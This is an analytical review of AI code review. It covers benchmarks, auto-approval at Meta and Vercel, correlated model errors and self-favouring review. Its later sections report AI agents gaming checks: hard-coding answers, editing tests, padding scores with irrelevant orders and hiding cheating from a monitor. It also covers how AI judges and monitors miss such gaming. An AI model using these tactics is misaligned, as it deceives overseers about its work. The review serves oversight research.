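Using several agents cost more per extra bug found than using a better prompt. In the most successful arrangement, GPT-5.6 Sol produced five separate reviews and another agent merged them. This raised recall by 4.7 points and multiplied the cost by 5.55. On 100 changes like those in the benchmark, each with one known bug, the better prompt would help Opus 4.8 find about six more bugs for an extra $18, or roughly $3 each. Merging five reviews by Sol would find about five more for an extra $800, or roughly $170 each.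 The cost per extra bug would be higher in practice for both methods because many changes have no serious bug.

Trying the prompt first therefore makes sense, as does testing it again whenever the model changes. For Opus 5, the comprehensive prompt made almost no difference to bugs that people had caught and slightly reduced recall at five for escaped ones. Yang and colleagues think newer models have already learned the behaviour that such prompts used to encourage.

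### False alarms

To measure false alarms, researchers have to give AI reviewers correct changes as well as faulty ones. Shen and colleagues did this with 90 changes that coding agents had written to fix problems in Django. All 90 had passed the original SWE-bench tests, but after running stronger tests and rechecking the results, the researchers classified 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. Three Claude 5.5 models then reviewed each change at three levels of effort and either accepted or rejected it.

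At its default effort, Opus 5.5 accepted 26 of the 55 wrong changes and rejected two of the 35 correct ones. Across all models and settings, the reviewers accepted 45–78% of the wrong changes and rejected 6–20% of the correct ones.

Shen and colleagues estimate that about one in six agent-written Django changes that pass the original tests is wrong. Out of 1,000 such changes, Opus 5.5 at its default effort would reject 88 of the 167 wrong ones and about 48 of the 833 correct ones. That would raise the share of accepted changes that are correct from 83% to 91%. More effort would hardly help, since the high setting caught only one more than the default out of 55 wrong changes.

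The stronger tests may make the reviewers look worse than they are, because some of the tests check behaviour that the original problem report did not clearly ask for. A language model judged that the report required the tested behaviour for only six of the wrong changes, but not for 32. Some of the changes that the reviewers accepted may therefore have been good enough.

Companies report low rates of false alarms. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), the company's engineers mark fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect, though they may not mark every incorrect one. Trębacz and colleagues report that programmers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. Some of the other comments may also have been correct, since a programmer can agree with a comment but decide that the fault is too minor to fix.

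Neither company's figure shows how many bugs the reviewer missed, and a reviewer can miss most bugs even when most of its comments are useful. In a study by Pereira and colleagues, judges rated 78% of the comments from Google's reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, as useful, but the tool caught only 8.1% of the known defects.

### People and AI reviewing together

Yang and colleagues also report that human reviewers caught 50% of CRBugBench's bugs, and that people and Opus 5 together would have caught 82.1%. The 50% is entirely a result of how the researchers built the benchmark, which has 500 bugs that people had caught and 500 that people had missed. If they had chosen 900 and 100 instead, the human score would have been 90%. The benchmark therefore can't show whether AI reviewers are better than people.

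AI can still add to human review. Opus 5 found 321 of the 500 escaped bugs, all of which had got past the original review, if there was one. The 82.1% figure adds these to the 500 bugs that people had caught, for a total of 821 out of 1,000.

Yang and colleagues report that people were better than agents at catching maintainability problems (code that is hard to change later) and worse at catching severe bugs. Some of this difference may come from how the benchmark's bugs were selected. Users are likely to notice and report a severe bug that escapes review, but awkward code that escapes may never cause a failure anybody would report, so the benchmark would not count it as something human reviewers missed.

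The 82.1% also holds only if people would still find the same bugs after seeing the AI's comments. An older experiment gives reason to doubt this. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 experienced developers review small programs into which the researchers had inserted faults. The developers completed 72 reviews that the researchers could compare. They did a third of these without help, started another third from a review by GPT-4 (through ChatGPT Plus), and started the rest from a list of all the inserted faults, which the researchers presented as the work of an AI.

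Developers who worked alone found a median of 50% of the inserted faults. Those who started from GPT-4's review also found 50%, even though GPT-4 had pointed out 42% on average. If they had kept those and found half of the rest themselves, they would have reached about 71%. Instead, they mostly commented on the lines GPT-4 had flagged and found few further faults. They reported a larger number of minor problems than the developers who worked alone, but not a larger number of severe ones.

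The AI reviews did not save time either. Developers took 42 minutes on average without help, 56 with GPT-4's review and 57 with the complete list, though the differences were too uncertain to show that AI slowed them down. They still had to read each comment and check it against the code. Developers with AI help were no more confident in their reviews, perhaps because a list of faults does not explain how a program works.

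GPT-4 is far behind current models, and Tufano and colleagues warn that their experiment may have been too small to detect some effects. A current AI reviewer would give developers a much better list to start from, and developers in the experiment who received the complete list kept nearly everything on it. But the list could still draw developers' attention away from bugs the AI missed. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing people the AI's review only after they have finished their own, which would protect their independent judgement but would not reduce the amount of code they have to read.

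In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI review reported no less difficulty keeping up with pull requests than those who did not. AI review may still help, since the teams with the longest queues may be the most likely to adopt it.

AI reviewers also comment on a narrower range of subjects than people do. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong et al., 2026) found that more than 95% of AI agents' comments were about defects or ways to improve the code. Human reviewers also asked questions to understand the change, discussed its tests and passed on knowledge. The code tended to grow longer and more complex when developers adopted AI suggestions than when they adopted human ones, so an AI reviewer can remove a bug but leave people more code to read later.

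### Bugs that caused real incidents

Benchmarks treat most bugs as equally important, but a company cares more about those that break its service. At Anthropic, an engineer proposed a one-line change that looked routine, and the AI reviewer pointed out that it would stop the service from checking users' identities. The engineer fixed it before merging and later said they would not have noticed the problem alone.

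In its June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes a broader test of the reviewer on past incidents at claude.ai, its website for using Claude. The company found that the tool would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind those incidents before they reached users, if it had reviewed every change. That is about half Opus 5's recall on the escaped bugs in CRBugBench. The bugs behind the incidents may have been harder to catch, since they had got past skilled engineers and whatever checks the company was using at the time.

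Anthropic does not say how many incidents there were or how many false alarms the tool would have raised. The test also assumes that someone would have acted on each correct comment. Even so, preventing a third of these failures would be very valuable to a company with millions of users. The other two thirds would still have reached users unless a person or another check had caught the bugs.

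## What happens when a company lets software approve changes?

When an AI reviewer only comments, a person still decides whether a change goes ahead. In November 2022, Meta wrote that it required a review of every diff, "without exception" (Meta, 2022). By May 2026, when Adams and colleagues described RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), software at Meta was approving and landing large numbers of diffs that no person had read.

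### One change on its way through RADAR

Suppose RACER, Meta's agent for routine coding jobs, deletes a function that nothing else in the program seems to use. RACER works from runbooks, prepared prompts that each describe one kind of job. It makes the edit in an isolated environment, runs some checks and submits a diff. RADAR then determines whether a person has to review the diff.

RADAR first sorts diffs by whether a human or a bot wrote them, then sorts the bots' diffs by source. To qualify, a runbook must have caused no production incidents (serious failures in the live service) over the previous 60 days, and people must have reverted or rejected few of its diffs in that time. It must also have landed enough diffs for its record to be a meaningful test. Two runbooks that make identical edits can therefore be treated differently. Each runbook also has a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000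 diffs.

Some diffs always go to a person, including changes to open-source code, to code that falls under US financial reporting law, and to anything that needs an additional review. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or that work on sensitive code. It also blocks runbooks with certain words in their names, such as "test", so that agents can't alter the company's test infrastructure without human oversight. This is sensible, since some models have cheated by rewriting tests. But the block depends on the runbook's name, so one called "repair failing checks" might get through.

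A model then predicts how likely the diff is to cause an incident and gives it a risk score. RADAR ranks diffs by this score and lets only the safest continue. A diff from an ordinary AI source must be in the safest 20%. One from a runbook that Meta has approved for looser treatment can be anywhere in the safest 50%, while a human-written diff must be in the safest 5%.

| Source of the diff | Default risk threshold | Does an AI reviewer read each diff? |
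|---|---|---|
| Person | Safest 5% | Yes |
| Ordinary AI source | Safest 20% | Yes |
| Approved runbook with a strong record | Safest 50% | Yes |
| Program that applies a fixed rule | None | No |

People face the strictest threshold. Adams and colleagues say only that human-written and bot-written diffs differ in risk and volume, but one likely reason is that a person's next diff could do anything, while a runbook repeats a narrow job with a known record. The fixed-rule programs in the last row make mechanical edits, such as replacing an old command with a new one everywhere. Meta vets the rule once and then accepts all the diffs it produces.

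Parts of Meta can set their own risk-score thresholds. One organisation has relaxed its threshold for bots so far that the score effectively no longer matters, and it relies on the AI reviewer instead.

The AI reviewer reads the code and sorts the edits into types. Meta considers some types safe, including deleting unused code, changing comments, and adding logging or tests. The reviewer can also approve edits that change what the program does, if it judges them correct and low-risk. It approves a diff only if it finds no risk signal, such as a bug, a security hole or a major restructuring, and rates its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. A rating of 8 doesn't mean that the reviewer is right 80% of the time.

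If the automatic checks also pass, a person has a set period to reject the deletion before it is merged. Meta releases new code in stages and monitors it, so engineers have a chance to withdraw a faulty change before it reaches everyone.

The process is slightly different for human-written diffs. The author must have an eligible role and belong to a team whose members take turns responding to failures. If the diff passes the first set of checks, the author can land it immediately and a colleague reviews it afterwards. Passing a second, stricter set can remove the need for that review too.

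### What Meta measured

By the time of the study, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720 of them, and it was reviewing up to 25,000 a day. RACER was landing only about 3,000 diffs a week and would have needed two years to land that many, so most of the landed diffs probably came from other sources. Adams and colleagues don't break down the results by source, so it is hard to know how many of these changes were mechanical and how many needed judgement.

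People reverted RADAR-reviewed diffs at one third the rate of other diffs, and those diffs caused incidents at one fiftieth the rate. Both rates count all the diffs RADAR reviewed, including some 200,000 that it did not land. People may have landed some of those later, but a diff that never lands can't cause an incident. If none of them landed, the incident rate per landed diff would be about one thirty-first of the rate for other diffs, and the revert rate would be just over half. Those would still be good results, though the revert rate would be much less impressive.

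Adams and colleagues also report that RADAR reduced the median time to close a diff by "over 330%", although a time cannot fall by more than 100%. They compared the time from publishing to closing for RADAR's diffs and for diffs that people reviewed, but they don't explain how they calculated the percentage. DX interprets it as 3.3 times faster, a reduction of about 70%, which would shorten ten hours to about three. If it means that the human-reviewed diffs took 330% longer, ten hours would become about 2.3. The time that diffs spent waiting for and undergoing review fell by 35%.

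Automation may not account for all of the time saved. Deleting an unused function usually takes less discussion than redesigning a payment system, so RADAR's diffs would probably have closed sooner than average even if people had reviewed them.

### Safe changes or good review?

The same problem affects the incident rate. RADAR selects diffs that a model predicts are safe, often from sources with clean records, and then rejects any in which the AI reviewer finds a risk. We would expect such diffs to cause few incidents even if the AI reviewer never caught a bug.

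An earlier test of the risk score gives a rough idea of how much selection could contribute. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) trained several models on past diffs, labelled by whether each had caused an incident, and tested them on about 181,000 later diffs, 305 of which had caused incidents. The best model ranked about 270 of those 305 (88.5%) in the riskier half and about 35 in the safer half, so the safer half had roughly one eighth the incident rate of the riskier half. No AI reviewer had approved any of these diffs, so the difference came entirely from sorting them by risk.

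One eighth is still much more than one fiftieth. RADAR's other rules could account for much of the difference, because a runbook with no recent incidents is a safer source than most, and a diff that changes only comments can hardly cause an incident. The AI reviewer may also have caught real faults. The published figures are not enough to separate these effects. The diffs in the older test had also gone through Meta's normal human review, so they don't show what would happen if people stopped reading the safer half.

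Sending safer diffs to RADAR also makes the comparison group look worse. In the older test, about 0.17% of all diffs caused an incident. If the safer half had gone to RADAR, the rate among the remaining diffs would have been about 0.30%, even with no change to the code. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign diffs to RADAR at random and that other differences could explain the results.

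Adams and colleagues also had experts examine the incidents from RADAR's diffs. According to a footnote, "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer", which probably means the experts thought a human reviewer would have missed them all. If so, this is the paper's most direct evidence that removing human review did little harm. But Adams and colleagues don't say how many incidents there were or how the experts decided, and the experts were judging a decision their own company had already made.

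Incident and revert counts also leave out some of the damage. Suppose the function that RACER deleted was still in use, but only by a program that prepares a report each January. A diff that lands in May would look successful for eight months. When the report fails, an engineer might restore the function in a new diff, and Meta would record neither a revert nor an incident. If the report instead came out with a wrong total, people might never notice. Adams and colleagues accept that engineers can fix faults without declaring an incident and may blame the wrong diff when several land close together. But some reverts are only precautions, so the revert rate can also overstate the harm.

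Neither measure covers the other purposes of review, such as keeping code easy to change or spreading knowledge of it. Adams and colleagues think the loss of shared knowledge is acceptable so far, because RADAR's diffs are "qualitatively different from the typical human-reviewed diff". That difference is a reasonable defence of the policy, but it is also a reason not to judge the quality of review by comparing the two groups' incident rates.

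Meta has since loosened the system by raising one risk threshold from the safest 25% of diffs to the safest 50%, after which RADAR approved about 60% of eligible diffs. Adams and colleagues write that safety did not get worse, but they give only combined rates for all 535,000 diffs, not separate rates for before and after the change. Incidents could have risen among the newly eligible diffs without this being visible in the combined rates.

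Meta could measure what human review would have added by sending a random sample of RADAR-approved diffs to human reviewers before landing them and counting the real defects the reviewers find. Incidents are too rare to be a practical measure. At one fiftieth of the 0.17% rate in the older data, about one in 30,000 RADAR-approved diffs would cause an incident.

### A closer comparison at Vercel

Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* compares changes that are more alike. Vercel, a company that hosts websites, used to require human approval for every pull request in this repository, which holds its marketing site, documentation and customer dashboards. More than half of those approvals came without a comment.

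Vercel now has a language model label each pull request as high or low risk. Changes to payments, security or logins count as high-risk and need a person's approval. Changes to page styling, documentation or tests usually count as low-risk, and an agent approves them. Approval depends on the kind of change, not on a search for bugs. This means an agent can approve changes to tests, which Meta's rule about runbook names is meant to prevent.

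Vercel merged 671 of the low-risk pull requests without human review and later reverted none of them. It reverted two of the 513 low-risk pull requests that people reviewed. Chance could easily explain a difference of two reverts. Vercel calculated that the true revert rate without review could be as high as 0.6%, compared with 0.39% for the reviewed changes. Skipping review could therefore have raised the rate by half without this test detecting it.

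Vercel did not choose the reviewed changes at random, though it calls them a control group. These 513 changes make up 43% of the low-risk changes, the same share that Vercel says received voluntary reviews. Engineers may have asked for a review when they were less sure of their work, which would make the reviewed group riskier to begin with. Vercel also sells the agent that approves the changes.

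Even so, this is better evidence than Meta's on whether skipping human review does harm, because both groups had the same risk label. It supports skipping mandatory review of styling and documentation, where mistakes tend to be visible and easy to undo. It provides little evidence about less visible faults in code that handles data, which Vercel still sends to human reviewers.

### Sending people to the riskier changes

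Letting software approve changes can help a company even if AI reviewers are worse than people. If human reviewers have ten hours a week and spend six of them on harmless edits, a system that approves those edits leaves them ten hours instead of four for the rest. The company gains if the extra attention prevents more harm than the unread edits cause.

Vercel's reviewers seemed to benefit. Their load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five, and large high-risk changes waited nine hours for a first review instead of almost 25. Reviewers raised security concerns on 27.2% of high-risk changes, up from 6.3%. Some of that increase may have come from the visible warning label, which gave them a reason to look for problems.

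Even when the model labelled changes high-risk, people rubber-stamped about 12% of them, much as before. Only one change caused an incident during Vercel's trial. It altered how the site redirected visitors, and a person approved it even though the model had labelled it high-risk.

*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, published by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues in July 2026, reports a randomised trial at Meta that tested the effect of giving risky code changes extra attention. Over five weeks, Meta took 15,794 diffs from the riskiest 5% and randomly gave about half of them an additional reviewer, usually someone who knew the code or had worked with the author. Authors who tried to land a diff without dealing with the risk saw a warning, which they could dismiss by giving a reason.

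Reviewers wrote 6% more comments on these diffs, and authors abandoned 13% more of them. 9.56% more diffs ended below the high-risk threshold, while the time from publishing to landing rose by only 0.45%. Because the assignment was random, the intervention almost certainly caused these differences. This is the strongest evidence that companies can use a risk score to get more review where they want it.

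The trial didn't measure whether the extra review prevented incidents. Paraspatki and colleagues used the risk score both to choose the diffs and to judge the outcome, and diff authors could avoid the extra reviewer by lowering their score. Some probably did this by making their code safer, but others may have lowered the score without making the code safer, much as a coding agent can pass a test without doing the work.

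### What the risk score has to get right

Reading less of the low-risk code makes sense only if the score puts most of the dangerous changes in the high-risk group. In the test by Abreu and colleagues, the best model put more than 10% of incidents in the safer half. When Meta used the score to decide which diffs could land during busy periods, people had normally reviewed them too, so a mistake by the model removed only one of several protections. In RADAR, the same mistake can mean that no person reads the diff.

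The score is based on which kinds of diff have caused incidents before, and Meta (2025) says it captures risk "imperfectly and at a statistical level". Abreu and colleagues trained their models on diffs from 2022 and early 2023, when coding agents wrote little of Meta's code, and warned that the models might get worse over time without retraining. An agent's mistakes may differ from a person's. For example, people are more likely to break something when they edit a file for the first time, but it is unclear what "experience" with a file would mean for an agent.

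The language models that Abreu and colleagues tested also took as input each diff's title and test plan, the author's account of how they checked the code. An agent that writes a diff can also write these, and a confident test plan might lower the diff's risk score even if the agent never ran the tests. Nobody has reported this at Meta. But Meta trained the models to predict accidents, and an agent that games its tests may produce code that resembles the safe examples in the training data.

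Another problem is that percentiles rank diffs against each other and set no limit on how risky a diff can be. If every diff became twice as likely to cause an incident and Meta updated the ranking, the safest half would still qualify.

Meta has added a check that relies less on such predictions. *Catching Bugs Before They Land* (Thummala, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes how language models write tests for each diff, meant to expose differences in the program's behaviour before and after the change. In one version, the model infers what the author intended and tests the likely points of failure. In another, it ignores the intention and treats the diff as a bug. Other models then filter out probable false alarms, and engineers examine some of what remains.

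This suits many of the diffs that RADAR considers safe, because deleting unused code should not change what a program does. If a test passes before RACER deletes a function and fails afterward, the function was probably in use. Thummala and colleagues argue that such tests can catch types of bugs that AI reviewers miss. The tests can still miss a difference that nobody thought to check for, such as the missing January report.

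A low incident rate per diff also doesn't limit the total number of incidents. Code changes to Meta's internal platforms and infrastructure rose by 220% in a year, while major technical and security incidents rose by 40%, according to TechSpot's summary of the Reuters investigation *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026). If both figures cover the same systems, incidents per change fell by more than half even as the total rose. One internal post from April attributed "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute" to agents without enough oversight. These reports don't link the increase to RADAR, whose own diffs seem to have caused few incidents.

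## Is an AI reviewer an independent check?

At Meta, RADAR lets one language model approve code that another may have written, and many other companies now do something similar. For its 2026 report on AI code review, LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, 325 of whom completed the survey. Kerner (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* that 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review and benefits if the practice looks normal, sponsored the survey.

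Most respondents (82%) said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, and 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags. But only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Verifying flags catches only false alarms. To find the faults that the AI reviewer missed, a company depends on people reading the code themselves, or on another AI that makes different mistakes.

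### What independence is worth

Suppose two reviewers each miss 28% of faults, about the share Claude Opus 5 missed in CRBugBench. If their errors are independent, the second reviewer misses 28% of the faults that got past the first, so about 8% of all faults (0.28 × 0.28) get past both. If their errors are identical, the second reviewer catches nothing new and 28% get through.

Real pairs of reviewers fall somewhere in between, partly because some faults are hard for everyone. If half of the faults are easy and each reviewer misses 6% of them, while the other half are hard and each misses 50%, each reviewer still misses 28% overall. But even if the two have nothing else in common, about 13% of all the faults will get past both, because a quarter of the hard ones do.

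If a request is ambiguous and the model that writes the code misreads it, an AI reviewer with the same tendencies may misread it the same way and find nothing wrong.

### How often models make the same mistakes

The largest study of shared errors used exam questions and CVs, not code. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. In one set of 71, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have matched a third of the time. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people would probably also match more often than chance. More worryingly, accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. A company that buys its AI reviewer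 from a second supplier may therefore get less independence as the best models improve.

A vote among models can fail when they make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

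Voting worked better for programs. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a system runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tried this with 48 versions written by agents. The versions shared some faults, but combining them in threes still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 had no failures. The rest must have averaged about 416 failures each, more than the average single program. Voting removed faults that only one version had, but could not help when two versions failed together.

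In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) found that models from four companies tend to fail on the same tasks. They gave ten models 280 series of 20 programming requests, in which each request built on the code the model had already written. On the first attempt, all ten models completed the same 16% of the series, and none completed another 16%. If the models had failed independently, the researchers would have expected fewer than one series of either kind.

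In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten programs, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each. When reviewing this work in a new session, the same model found 56 of the 150 errors, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. Both models found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85. Two independent reviewers with those scores would have found about 96, while two whose findings overlapped completely would have found 64. The pair therefore got about two thirds of the benefit of full independence.

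Two reviews by Claude together found only 64 errors. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the mixed pair may have beaten the Claude pair partly because GPT-5.4 is the better reviewer. The counts are also rough, because a program matched the reviews to the planted errors and nobody checked the matches by hand. Yang and colleagues found that pooling reviews by three different models helped no more than pooling three by the same model.

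Song's figures also show how a company can underestimate the errors that remain when its reviewers miss the same ones. GPT-5.4 found 35 of the 56 errors that Claude found, or 62.5%. If the two reviewers were independent, GPT-5.4 should have found about 62.5% of all the errors, and since it found 64, the total would be about 102. A company that relied on this estimate would think 17 errors remained after both reviews, when there were 65.

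### When a model reviews its own code

Code review normally excludes the author because people are bad at seeing their own mistakes. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues found a similar weakness in language models in *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026). They asked models to rate the same code change both in a new conversation and in the conversation where the model had just written it. Models tended to rate the change as more correct and less risky in the original conversation, especially when the code was wrong.

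When a model reviewed changes in a new conversation, it would rate a working change above a faulty one in about 99 of 100 randomly chosen pairs. In the original conversation, this fell to between 89 and 92. In another test, a model was five times as likely to approve insecure code if it had written the code earlier in the same conversation. Just telling a model that it was the author did not have this effect. A company can therefore easily avoid much of the problem by starting a new session for the review.

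A model can still favor its own code when it reviews it in a new session. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models each review 1,090 wrong and 1,090 correct solutions, written in equal numbers by all ten. Every review took place in a new session, with the author's identity removed. Several models were still more likely to accept their own wrong solutions.

| Reviewer | Accepted its own wrong solutions | Accepted other models' wrong solutions |
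|---|---|---|
| Three OpenAI models | 68–82% | 37–52% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94% | 88% |
| GLM-5.3 | 98% | 94% |

The OpenAI models also rejected 14–34% of their own correct solutions, compared with 45–61% of other models' correct solutions. A model may interpret a request the same way each time and approve code that matches its interpretation, even if that interpretation is wrong. Or the models may have recognised their own style. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. If a model does misread a request the same way each time, having it review the code in a new session won't help.

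The reviewers were poor at judging any model's code. Overall, the ten models were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Seven of them accepted 77–95% of the wrong solutions, and the three OpenAI models rejected 41–58% of the correct ones.

This is far worse than the results on CRBugBench, probably because the tests were so different. Reviewers in CRBugBench only had to list their findings, and many of its code changes predate coding agents. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, the reviewer had to give a verdict on code that its author had usually tested and decided was finished, so many obvious mistakes were already gone. Some solutions may also have failed because the request was unclear, since language models wrote the requests and people have not yet checked them. Even so, companies that use AI to review agents' finished work give it much the same task.

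### Do AI judges notice cheating?

In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared ways to detect reward hacking. They gave three coding agents 154 hard contest problems and let them edit the visible tests and the program that ran them, but kept other tests hidden. The agents hard-coded answers in at most 2.1% of cases on the 145 clearly stated problems, and in 22–44% of cases on the other nine, which had faulty or arbitrary tests.

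Hidden tests were an unreliable sign of cheating. Fourteen solutions passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven were reward hacks, three were shortcuts that worked only for some inputs, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three other shortcuts passed the hidden tests too.

Checking for changes to the test files was even less informative. It flagged six runs, all by Google's Gemini and all with correct solutions. In five, the agent deleted the tests after passing them, apparently to tidy up. In the sixth, it edited the testing program, which the researchers counted as reward hacking.

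The AI judges did best. GPT-5, given the problem and the solution, raised one false alarm and missed no known hacks on the clearly stated problems. On the nine faulty problems, it raised two false alarms and missed two hacks. In both misses, a test expected a wrong answer that the judge could not see. The set used to score the judges contained only 12 hacks, too few to rank the best of them.

The human review behind these scores covered 27 solutions, nearly all flagged by an automatic check. The researchers spot-checked some of the others and assumed the rest were honest, so a hack that every check missed would probably not count as a miss. Gabor and colleagues also expect cheating to be harder to detect in larger programs than in contest solutions.

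Later results support that expectation. The best judges in *RH-Detect* (2026) were more than 93% accurate overall, but the four strongest were 11–16 percentage points less accurate on the two sources with long records of agents using tools. One of those sources, TRACE, comes from *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026). *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) reports that the best model tested in the TRACE paper scored 63% when it could compare several records and 45% when it could not.

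A judge's accuracy also depends on what it can see. In *Terminal Wrench* (2026), GPT-5.4 caught 82% of hacks and wrongly flagged 5% of runs without hacks when it could read the agents' reasoning. When it saw only the agents' actions and their results, it caught 44% of hacks. OpenAI's 2025 monitor also caught fewer hacks without the chain of thought. A code reviewer often sees even less than an agent's actions and their results.

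Giving the reviewer the agent's own account of a change can also backfire, because a persuasive account can sway the reviewer. A company could let the reviewer examine the record of what the agent did, but withhold the agent's summary until the reviewer has reached a verdict.

Kezendirane's own small experiment shows how a judge can miss cheating even when it has the evidence. Agents had to match orders with delivery records, and their score was the share of orders on their list that they had marked complete. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the most capable of the three judges, caught 9 of 14 attempts to cheat and wrongly flagged only one of 35 honest failures. Kezendirane then tried a trick that the instructions did not mention: adding irrelevant orders to the list and completing those. An agent that has completed two of its four orders scores 50%, but adding and completing two irrelevant ones raises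 its score to 67%.

Gemini usually described the extra orders correctly but flagged none of the 25 runs in the main test of this trick. Its instructions defined manipulation as anything that raises the score without real progress. A smaller model flagged all 25, but its explanations described things that had not happened. A simple two-rule program caught every familiar kind of cheating but had no rule for this one.

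### Making AI review into evidence

A company can get better evidence from AI review by using a different model from the one that wrote the code, because this avoids any extra leniency a model shows towards its own work. But the company still has to trust that the two models' other mistakes differ and that the reviewer is good enough. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 review and rewrite solutions to 116 contest problems without running the code.

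| Author | No review | GPT-5.5 reviews | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% correct | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% correct | 82.8% | 91.4% |

Review by the other model improved GPT-5.5's results but worsened Claude's, which were better to begin with. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, 13 problems went from solved to unsolved and only three went from unsolved to solved. A reviewer that only comments would do less damage, but a programmer or agent might still follow its bad advice.

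Running the code can make a finding much less dependent on the reviewer's judgement. If an AI reviewer reports that a program crashes when it opens an empty file, anyone can open an empty file with it and check. But this only confirms faults that the reviewer already suspected. For subtler faults, the company also has to trust the reviewer's idea of what the program should do.

Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers ran their own tests in at least 94% of reviews and still did little better than chance. Even the best tests, written by Opus 5.5, failed the wrong solution and passed the matching correct one in only 13% of pairs. In a separate check, four models wrote tests from the request alone, and those tests rejected the human developers' correct solution 44–70% of the time. If a model misreads a request and writes a test based on that misreading, passing the test is very little evidence that the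 code is correct.

A company can plant known faults to measure how many its reviewer finds. If it plants 50 and the reviewer finds 40, the estimated recall is 80%, with an uncertainty range of about 67% to 89%. The company has to remove the planted faults before release and assume that they resemble the faults it doesn't know about. Kezendirane's Gemini judge caught all ten scripted examples of familiar cheating but none of the unfamiliar kind, so a company that planted only familiar examples would have measured a recall of 100%. If a language model invents the planted faults, they may also be the kind that language models produce most easily.

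People can look for unknown kinds of fault by reading a random sample of approved changes, as Meta could do with the changes RADAR approves. Reading only suspicious-looking ones would miss mistakes that look correct. Suppose an engineer reads 100 approved changes and finds no serious fault. The true rate of faulty changes could still be as high as 3%, or about 6% if the engineer notices only half of such faults, which was the median in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues. At a company that merges 10,000 such changes a month, up to about 600 could be faulty each month.

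The company therefore has to trust its readers' skill and give them enough time. It also has to accept that a sample will usually miss rare disasters. If one approved change in 1,000 is disastrous, a sample of 100 has less than a 10% chance of including one.

### How much independence is enough?

Supporters of AI review could reply that these standards are too strict, since human reviewers share assumptions with their colleagues and so are not independent either. An AI reviewer can read every line of every change and, as Monperrus points out, doesn't get tired. If the alternative is a quick glance or no review, a partly independent check is a clear improvement.

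Better reviewers can also make up for a lack of independence. Two independent reviewers that each miss 28% of faults together miss about 8%, and so would two identical reviewers that each missed only 8%. The CRBugBench results suggest that AI reviewers are improving quickly. They are also easier to test than people, because a company can run them on the same planted faults whenever the model changes. Doing that with engineers would be tedious and expensive.

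This reply is convincing for ordinary bugs, because even an imperfect AI reviewer catches many that people miss. It is weaker for mistakes that neither the author nor the reviewer recognises, because those remain after the others have been caught. Opus 5.5 was the best of Cuadron and Gupta's ten reviewers at telling wrong solutions from correct ones, but it still accepted 77% of the wrong ones.

Cuadron and Gupta also tried an outside check, based on tests that the projects' developers had written and that the agents could neither see nor change. After each failed request, they told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the code. The average share of series completed rose from 51% to 59%, and after a successful repair, the next request was no more likely to fail than if the code had been right all along.

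## Can misaligned models still be corrected by trial and error if few people read the code?

AI companies correct misaligned models, which pursue something other than what people want, by trial and error. They train or release a model, notice what it does wrong, fix the cause and repeat. The agents in Cuadron and Gupta's last experiment repaired code in a similar way after it failed an outside test. Iterative correction doesn't require anyone to foresee every failure, but it relies on people noticing the failures that occur, which is harder if few people read what the models write.

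### What correction needs

Correcting a model by trial and error works only if a failure leaves a trace, somebody looks at the trace and recognises the failure, and they can check that the fix worked.

OpenAI met all four requirements when its model learned to end programs before their tests had finished. The trick left traces in the code and in the model's notes, the researchers and their monitor were reading both and recognised it, and the rate of hacking fell after OpenAI fixed the bug. The fourth requirement was not met when Baker and colleagues penalised a model for setting off the monitor. The model went on cheating, but anyone who judged the penalty by the monitor alone would have thought it had worked.

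Unread code most directly threatens the second requirement, that someone investigates failures. The trace usually survives, because a company keeps its code whether or not anyone reads it. But if nobody investigates nine failures out of ten, skill at recognising faults helps only with the tenth. That skill is the third requirement, and it weakens more gradually as people lose touch with code they don't read. The fourth is at risk whenever an agent also writes the program that checks the fix, because nobody reads that program either.

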